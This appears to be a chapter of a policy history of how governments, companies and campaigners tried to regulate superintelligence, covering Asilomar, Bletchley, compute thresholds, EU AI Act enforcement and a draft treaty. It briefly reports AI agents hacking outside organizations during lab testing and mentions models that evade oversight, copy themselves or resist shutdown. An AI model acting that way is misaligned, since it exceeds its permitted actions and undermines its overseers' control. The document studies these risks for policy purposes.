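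The rest of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) dealt mainly with driverless cars, drones, care robots and who should pay when a robot causes harm. Members called it essential that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times" and asked for research into long-term risks, but they wanted legislation only on questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", which left out most of what the recital called long-term. An annex contained a voluntary code of conduct for engineers and a model license under which designers were to build in "kill switches".

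The resolution was a formal request to the European Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws. The Commission could refuse but had to give reasons, as Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* explained. The Commission never proposed a law specifically on robots. In September 2022 it proposed a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which it withdrew in 2025.

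### The Asilomar Principles and California's endorsement

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) were the most explicit early text on superintelligence. Researchers, lawyers and philosophers worked out the 23 short statements at a private conference that January. The last would allow people to build superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit all of humanity, not a single state or organization. Under another, AI systems that can rapidly improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Under a third, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI because experts do not agree on them.

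The principle on superintelligence sets a condition for building it rather than opposing it. It does not specify who decides which ideals are widely shared, or what happens to a company that ignores them. That vagueness probably helped attract signatures, since the head of an AI company could sign without changing any plans. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed, as did Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. By 2025 the same institute was asking for a prohibition on building superintelligence.

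Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, took the principles to the legislature. He predicted in Techwire's *How Should the State Handle AI Legislation?* that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". The legislature's resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reproduces all 23 and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI and related public policy. More than 60 of the Assembly's 80 members co-authored the resolution, according to a later analysis for the Assembly, and the State Senate passed it unanimously on August 30, 2018.

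California's legislators had endorsed a condition on building superintelligence, but the resolution's only requirement was that a clerk send copies to Kiley. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". In 2023 the Assembly passed a nearly identical resolution by 74 votes to 0. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) lists that resolution's referral to a Senate committee as the last action. California's first binding law on frontier models, SB 53, followed in 2025.

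### The dispute in the EU's expert group

In June 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 experts, including Jaan Tallinn, to write ethics guidelines for AI. The group based its principles on a study of six earlier lists, including the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles, so the institute's work reached officials in the European Union as well as California.

AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published in December 2018, contained a short passage on "potential longer-term concerns". It gave three examples: artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgments, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. According to a footnote, even if designers carefully gave such an AGI human values, nobody could be sure that those values would survive as each generation built the next. The experts who favored the passage reasoned that a very unlikely disaster still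 deserves some attention if it would do very great harm.

The draft called the passage "highly controversial", said the group's members could not agree on how far these things were a concern, and asked the public for comments. Avin and Belfield sent advice from the Cambridge center in *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*.

In the final guidelines of April 2019, the experts kept a shorter paragraph that recommended regular assessments of long-term concerns. They moved the examples to a footnote, where they added superintelligence and commented that many people considered such concerns unrealistic. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *EU ethics guidelines published* lists the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The first is human agency and oversight, but none deals specifically with superintelligence.

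The group had also softened its language on present-day uses of AI. A leaked earlier draft had set "red lines" for things that should not happen in the EU, but the published draft listed only "critical concerns", according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group who had worked on the red lines, wanted one of them to rule out AI that people can no longer understand or control. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the final text "a compromise of which I am not proud", though he thought it was the best in the world.

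The guidelines were voluntary. After a trial with companies and other organizations, the experts turned the seven requirements into a checklist that developers could use to assess themselves, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. They published the checklist in July 2020, nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

### Britain and the United Nations in 2021

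In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government wrote that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. The EU group had written that many experts disagreed, and the White House had said the risk should have little influence on policy, but the British strategy made neither qualification. It also gave the Office for AI, a government unit, the job of coordinating work to assess long-term risks. The strategy had no legal force. Two years later Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

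The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, which called for regulation to keep AI in line with shared global values. The recommendation covered AI in general and was part of a proposed Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024.

### How much of this was drafting

Very little of the official response between 2016 and 2022 consisted of drafting rules for superintelligence. Such a rule would have to define superintelligence, require or forbid some action, and put somebody in charge of checking compliance. No public body attempted all three before 2023. The Asilomar signatories came closest by demanding strict controls on self-improving systems, but they were private citizens and did not say what the controls should be. Public bodies mostly asked for research and monitoring, which was close to what Bostrom's institute had requested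 in 2016.

Officials had a reasonable excuse for not going further, because in 2017 they would probably have regulated the wrong thing. When the European Parliament asked for a legal definition of a smart robot that year, the features it listed included "at least a minor physical support", meaning some kind of body. A law based on that definition would not have covered ChatGPT or the frontier models that followed.

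Even without a definition, governments could have prepared by hiring people able to test advanced systems or by requiring the largest developers to disclose what they were building. The White House had recommended monitoring in 2016, but few governments had built much capacity for it by the time ChatGPT was released.

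## Companies ask for oversight and governments regulate the largest models, 2023 and 2024

Governments began drafting rules for advanced AI in 2023, when the public could try a capable general-purpose model and the heads of companies building such models asked for oversight. The texts drafted in 2023 and 2024 covered the largest existing models, and most relied on companies to cooperate.

### Why drafting began in 2023

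OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The company reported that it scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10% for its previous model. Other researchers later disputed the ranking, but legislators no longer had to rely on a philosopher's book to picture a general-purpose machine, because they could use one for $20 a month for tasks such as drafting a speech.

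Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. No leading company stopped. The request would have been hard to enforce because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it. Outsiders therefore could not tell which new systems were more powerful.

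On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models and withdraw licenses from companies that broke safety standards. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) reported that he called regulation "urgent". Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks.

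The sentence proposed no rule, which made it easy to sign, but it weakened the main excuse for inaction. In 2016 the field's leading scientific society had told the White House that most researchers doubted Bostrom's account of the danger. Now the heads of three leading laboratories had signed a warning about it. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met all three in May and announced in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts.

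### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

Six days after his testimony, Altman published *Governance of superintelligence* with his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of 2023. They made three proposals.

One of OpenAI's proposals was coordination among the leading developers. Governments could set up a project that existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year. Such a limit would require a unit for measuring capability, and nobody had one. OpenAI returned to the idea of a limit in its November 2026 essay.

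They also wanted an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The new agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Companies could first follow some of the future agency's likely requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. Under their proposal, the agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave each country to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

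They also proposed developing the technical means to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open research question. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the core of the problem within four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

"Governance of superintelligence" proposed exempting models below a high capability threshold, on the grounds that the risks of 2023's AI products were comparable to those of other internet technologies. GPT-4 would have been exempt.

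They did not propose a halt because, they said, the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year and the number of developers was rising, so a halt would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. But the agency they proposed would face much the same difficulty, since it would have to find every project above the threshold. If watching large data centers is enough to find those projects, it is also enough to enforce a halt; otherwise, some developers could escape the agency too.

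### What nuclear inspectors can count

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 in response to the "deep fears and expectations" surrounding nuclear technology, a phrase quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations by weighing containers, taking samples, attaching seals and reviewing camera footage. They also use a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb, which makes it clear how serious a loss of material is. One significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

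AI developers also depend on specialized chips and the electricity to run them, both of which inspectors could measure. OpenAI thought that tracking computing power and energy use could make an agency workable.

| What an inspector needs | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Kilograms of plutonium and enriched uranium | Chips, electricity and calculations used in training |
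| An amount that signals danger | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | No agreed amount |
| Signs of hidden activity | Radioactive traces and missing material | Power use, heat and chip sales |
| A product that is hard to copy | Yes | No; a trained model is a computer file |

The lack of a defined danger level is a serious gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only four set thresholds. Those four capped training at between 10^24 and 10^27 calculations, a thousandfold range. The computing power needed for a dangerous AI falls as programmers find better methods, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which is fixed by physics.

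Inspection is even harder because AI models are easy to copy. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, consists of 405 billion numbers called parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who finds one copy can't tell how many others exist, so an AI agency would have to catch a dangerous project during training.

Even with good measurements, the IAEA has failed to catch or stop some weapons programs. Iraq ran a secret program while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered the program's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The agency can report violations to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone.

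The comparison is weakest on who would accept inspection. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programs to the IAEA. An agency for superintelligence would have to inspect mainly companies in the United States and China, two of those five, and better measuring instruments cannot make either country accept inspection.

### From the Security Council to Bletchley

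On July 18, 2023, Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres supported creating a new UN body and named the IAEA as one possible model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the members that they could not leave the development of powerful AI to companies alone. Russia's delegate questioned whether the Council was the right place for the discussion. The members adopted no resolution.

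The first written results came that autumn. On October 30 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima process. The code's eleven actions include testing models before release, monitoring them afterward and protecting them from theft. It also asks developers to consider risks such as models copying themselves or training other models. This is close to the worry about recursive self-improvement, although the leaders did not mention superintelligence.

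Two days later, delegates from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that both the United States and China had endorsed the resulting text. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) stated that substantial risks might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, partly because people did not fully understand what the models could do.

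The European Union's expert group had left such concerns to a footnote in 2019, but the governments at Bletchley put the problem of control in the main text of their declaration. They promised very little, resolving to build a shared scientific understanding, develop policies suited to each country and meet again in 2024. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

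On November 2, a smaller group went further and supported bringing governments and developers together on testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), from the UK government, lists the supporters as ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China is not on the list, and the wider agreement on the danger did not extend to letting other governments examine the models.

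Governments also needed people who could test the models, and few employed any when ChatGPT appeared. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit, and Japan and others followed. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model, so both depended on voluntary access.

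Governments later dropped the word "safety" from the institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The Paris signatories of November 2026 call the institutes' joint body the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in a text published by Government.nl.

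### Seoul and the company safety frameworks

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the most specific promises of the period. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state which risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not make its risks tolerable.

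A safety framework links a dangerous capability to a required safeguard. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Testers check for this ability by, for example, comparing how well people plan the steps with the model and with only a web search. If the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, it must strengthen protection of the model's parameters against theft and block requests for help with such weapons.

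Anthropic first applied these measures in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. The framework worked as intended in this case, because Anthropic responded to uncertainty by adding protection rather than waiting for proof.

However, the company sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the framework. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A company losing customers to a careless rival has a reason to want such a clause. If several companies adopt it, the least cautious of them can lower the standard for the rest.

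Frameworks also work better against misuse than against loss of control. Developers know much more about how to build a filter that stops users from getting weapons advice than a safeguard that keeps working while the model itself may be trying to get around it. At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared risk thresholds, including for models able to escape human oversight. China did not sign their statement, and the Paris summit of 2025 ended without an agreed list of thresholds.

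### How a compute threshold works

A law that requires such precautions must identify the models it covers. Legislators chose computing power as the measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas tests can show what a model does only after at least some training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for an international "pause button", adds that compute can be counted objectively and lets regulators step in early.

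The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as one addition or one multiplication. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model makes a prediction using about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters after a wrong prediction takes about four more, which brings the total to about six.

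Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (405 × 10^9 parameters) × (15.6 × 10^12 tokens), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". It is well under half of the 10^26 threshold in President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) cites alongside the European one.

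| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US order)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, but Trump had already revoked the order |

The estimates come from Epoch AI. Because Europe's threshold was ten times lower, it covered models already on sale, while the American order targeted the next generation.

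Biden's order also covered large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the threshold at more than 10^20 operations per second, combined with fast networking between the machines. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of a cluster's maximum speed, so a month is more realistic. Tracking clusters could therefore show a government who could train a model with more than 10^26 operations before anyone did.

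### What compute thresholds miss

The amount of computation needed to train a model to a given ability keeps falling. A 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that it halved about every eight months for language models. If that rate holds for three years, a developer will be able to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, using only about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

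Meanwhile the leading companies keep spending more, so the same threshold covers more ordinary products. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can so become too low for companies with large budgets and too high for those with efficient methods.

Developers can also shift computation from training to use. A model that works on a problem for longer, or tries many answers and picks the best, often does better without more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might require only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with repeated attempts. None of the thresholds it reviews includes computing power used after training. Legislators chose training compute as the measure in 2023, before OpenAI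 released the first of its "reasoning" models, which rely heavily on computation during use.

Regulators also need accurate figures for training compute. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates the compute from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but with an error of that size the true figure could be 0.7 × 10^25, below the European threshold. A government can get much better figures by demanding a company's own records, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no government had an independent technical way to check them, or to detect a developer that split its training between several sites to stay below a reporting threshold.

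These faults are good reasons not to use compute as the only test of danger, but weaker reasons to drop it as a first filter, because a regulator with limited staff has to decide which models to examine first. The AI Act uses compute in roughly this way. The European Commission's *Article 51* defines systemic risk by a model's "high impact capabilities" and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Companies can contest the presumption with evidence about what their model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

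The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold in the official text was still 10^25 FLOP in July 2026.

### What became of the rules

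Biden's order was the shortest-lived. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, how they protected it, and how it had performed in safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finalized them. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. California's SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold.

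The European rules lasted because they are in a statute. Since August 2025 every provider of a general-purpose model has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the systemic risks, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

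In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to comply with the law. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies may meet the same duties in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers following the safety and security chapter must write a safety framework, much like those promised voluntarily at Seoul, and give it to the Commission's AI Office.

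The AI Office gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, examine models and order changes, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A further regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect eight days later. It specifies how companies must give access to their models and how the Commission conducts cases that may end in a fine.

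The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considered this remark new for Brussels. According to the European Commission, the Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control, recursive self-improvement and monitorability, which is how well developers can observe and understand what a model is doing.

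The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organizations during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the European Commission was looking into both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesman said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far.

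The outcome may depend on an exemption for research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that some lawyers argue the exemption puts testing outside the Act. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, Stanciuc writes. The question is important for any rule about superintelligence because a developer would probably run such a system inside the company first, and a law that applied only after release could take effect too late.

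Staffing also limits the AI Office. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Whether companies sought rules that suited them

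What large companies did outside public hearings gives some support to Andrew Ng's suspicion that they wanted rules to hold back competitors. In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022, arguing that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European market if it could not comply with the law, then withdrew the remark within days. In 2024 the company opposed a California safety bill and argued that such rules should come from Congress.

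Like the leading companies, the French startup Mistral AI lobbied against binding duties for general-purpose models, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation instead. The lobbying complicates Ng's account, because if such rules mainly protected the leading companies, those companies should have welcomed them, but they tried to weaken them.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that its position was consistent. Altman told senators that regulation should be stricter for companies like his than for small developers. Someone who believes that more capable systems are more dangerous can reasonably support licenses for future systems and oppose strict duties for present ones. Hinton had left Google before he signed the extinction statement, so he was not protecting an employer's market share.

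A threshold set just above a company's current products does not restrict the company until its products improve. The best evidence of a company's sincerity in asking for oversight is therefore how it behaves once a rule applies to its own models, and so far that evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the European code in 2025, though Meta refused. After the hacking incidents, both signatories voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for more.

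## Calls to prohibit superintelligence and a draft treaty, 2025

In 2025, campaigners who had asked governments to supervise the development of superintelligence began asking them to forbid it. The Future of Life Institute, for example, set conditions for building superintelligence in its Asilomar principles of 2017, asked for a six-month pause in its open letter of March 2023, and asked for a prohibition with no end date in its statement of October 2025.

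By then the milder requests had achieved little. No leading company had paused, Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules, and the Paris summit of February 2025 had ended without agreement on risk thresholds. But the campaigners lost some allies by making a stronger demand. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but none of them signed the call for a ban.

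### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until most scientists agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project. A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It contrasts this with AI tools, which it says may bring unprecedented health and prosperity.

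The two conditions are minimums, so governments could keep the ban even with scientific consensus and public support. The institute did not specify how many scientists make a consensus, how to measure public support, or who decides. This vagueness, like that of the Asilomar principles, made it easier for people who agree on little else to sign. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry and Meghan, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton among the supporters. About 800 people had signed when the institute released the statement on October 22. The total later reached at least 71,390, including 5,000 who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

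The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults. According to thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. The 64% included both people who wanted no superhuman AI until developers had shown it to be safe and controllable and people who never wanted it. The survey is good evidence that few Americans favor a race, but weaker evidence of support for a ban, because people can easily agree that a dangerous thing should wait until it is safe, and the survey did not measure what they would give up to enforce the delay.

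Some people who worry about AI refused to sign. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. Its condition about scientific consensus is also difficult to meet, because scientists can hardly agree that a superintelligence would be safe until they have studied systems close to one, and a strict ban would stop anyone from building those systems. A supporter can reply that researchers still have a great deal to learn from existing models, and that a one-sentence petition only has to state a goal. Ball's complaint about the statement is fair, but a month later researchers published a full draft treaty that addressed much of it.

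### Red lines and a report for former UN presidents

On September 22, 2025, a month before the statement, another group of campaigners issued a narrower demand, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviors of AI that they would never permit. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including 10 Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The list has since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organizations, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI.

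The organizers endorsed no particular red lines and left the choice to scientists and diplomats, but two of their examples bear directly on superintelligence. One would forbid systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization, and the other would forbid systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. Both are weaker than a ban on superintelligence, since a company could still pursue recursive self-improvement if someone authorized it. But testers can check whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown, while there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

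The organizers hoped that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly would at least pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or that willing states would open treaty talks. By early December 2025, governments had issued declarations about frontier models, including the leaders' call of September and the Paris Declaration, but had made no binding agreement on red lines.

The Council of Presidents, an association of former presidents of the UN General Assembly, had already commissioned a report on AGI from a panel led by the futurist Jerome Glenn, whose members included Yoshua Bengio and Jaan Tallinn. The panel warned in May 2025 that AGI might arrive within the decade. It recommended a special session of the General Assembly, an observatory to watch for early signs of AGI, a system for certifying that AGI is safe, a UN convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI. The panel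 was still proposing oversight, close to what OpenAI's leaders had proposed in 2023. The council has moral authority but no power over the UN's members, so the recommendations depended on a government taking them up.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

The nonprofit ControlAI sought support from legislators individually. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its statement by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The signatories in the House of Commons made up roughly 7% of its members. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* also lists more than 30 Canadian supporters and over 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries.

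These figures overstate the support for a ban. In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the signatories say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, but they ask only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A better measure is a letter of September 11, 2026, in which more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence. They also wanted him to pursue an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

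ControlAI drafted the bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on September 8. It would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, and would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes its definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This definition is based on what a system could do to the state, whereas Bostrom's compares a system's intellect with people's. The bill's definition avoids arguments about what counts as intelligence, but a prosecutor would have to prove that a machine could overpower the authorities. Because that proof should ideally come before the machine does so, the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting the precursors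 of superintelligence.

Bills from individual members very rarely become law in Britain, and the government refused to support this one. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was, however, exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Asked about international rules for superintelligence, a minister replied on September 28 that existing regulators would continue to handle most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That approach leaves a gap while a model is running only inside the company that built it.

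By late autumn, MPs had listed the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in the rules for AI, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee that people must remain in control of the technology, according to a transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He set out four principles for a global conversation about AI, none of which was a prohibition. ControlAI's head, Miotti, had argued against this kind of gradual approach in September, writing in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

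### The draft treaty: limits on training

The most detailed plan for a ban came in November 2025 from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The researchers describe their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

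The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the treaty presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would then only have to count the calculations used in training.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
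|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Developers report all code and data beforehand, use only approved methods, and need written consent from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low, at a tenth of Europe's threshold for extra duties. Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times as much computation as the treaty would allow, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, medical software and self-driving cars.

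Like the drafters of the European and American rules, Scher and colleagues settled for computation as a proxy for what models can do. They set the limit well below the level they considered dangerous to leave room for error.

### Which chips would come under inspection

The draft treaty would require governments to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find these clusters, move them into declared sites if necessary, and submit a register of their locations and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

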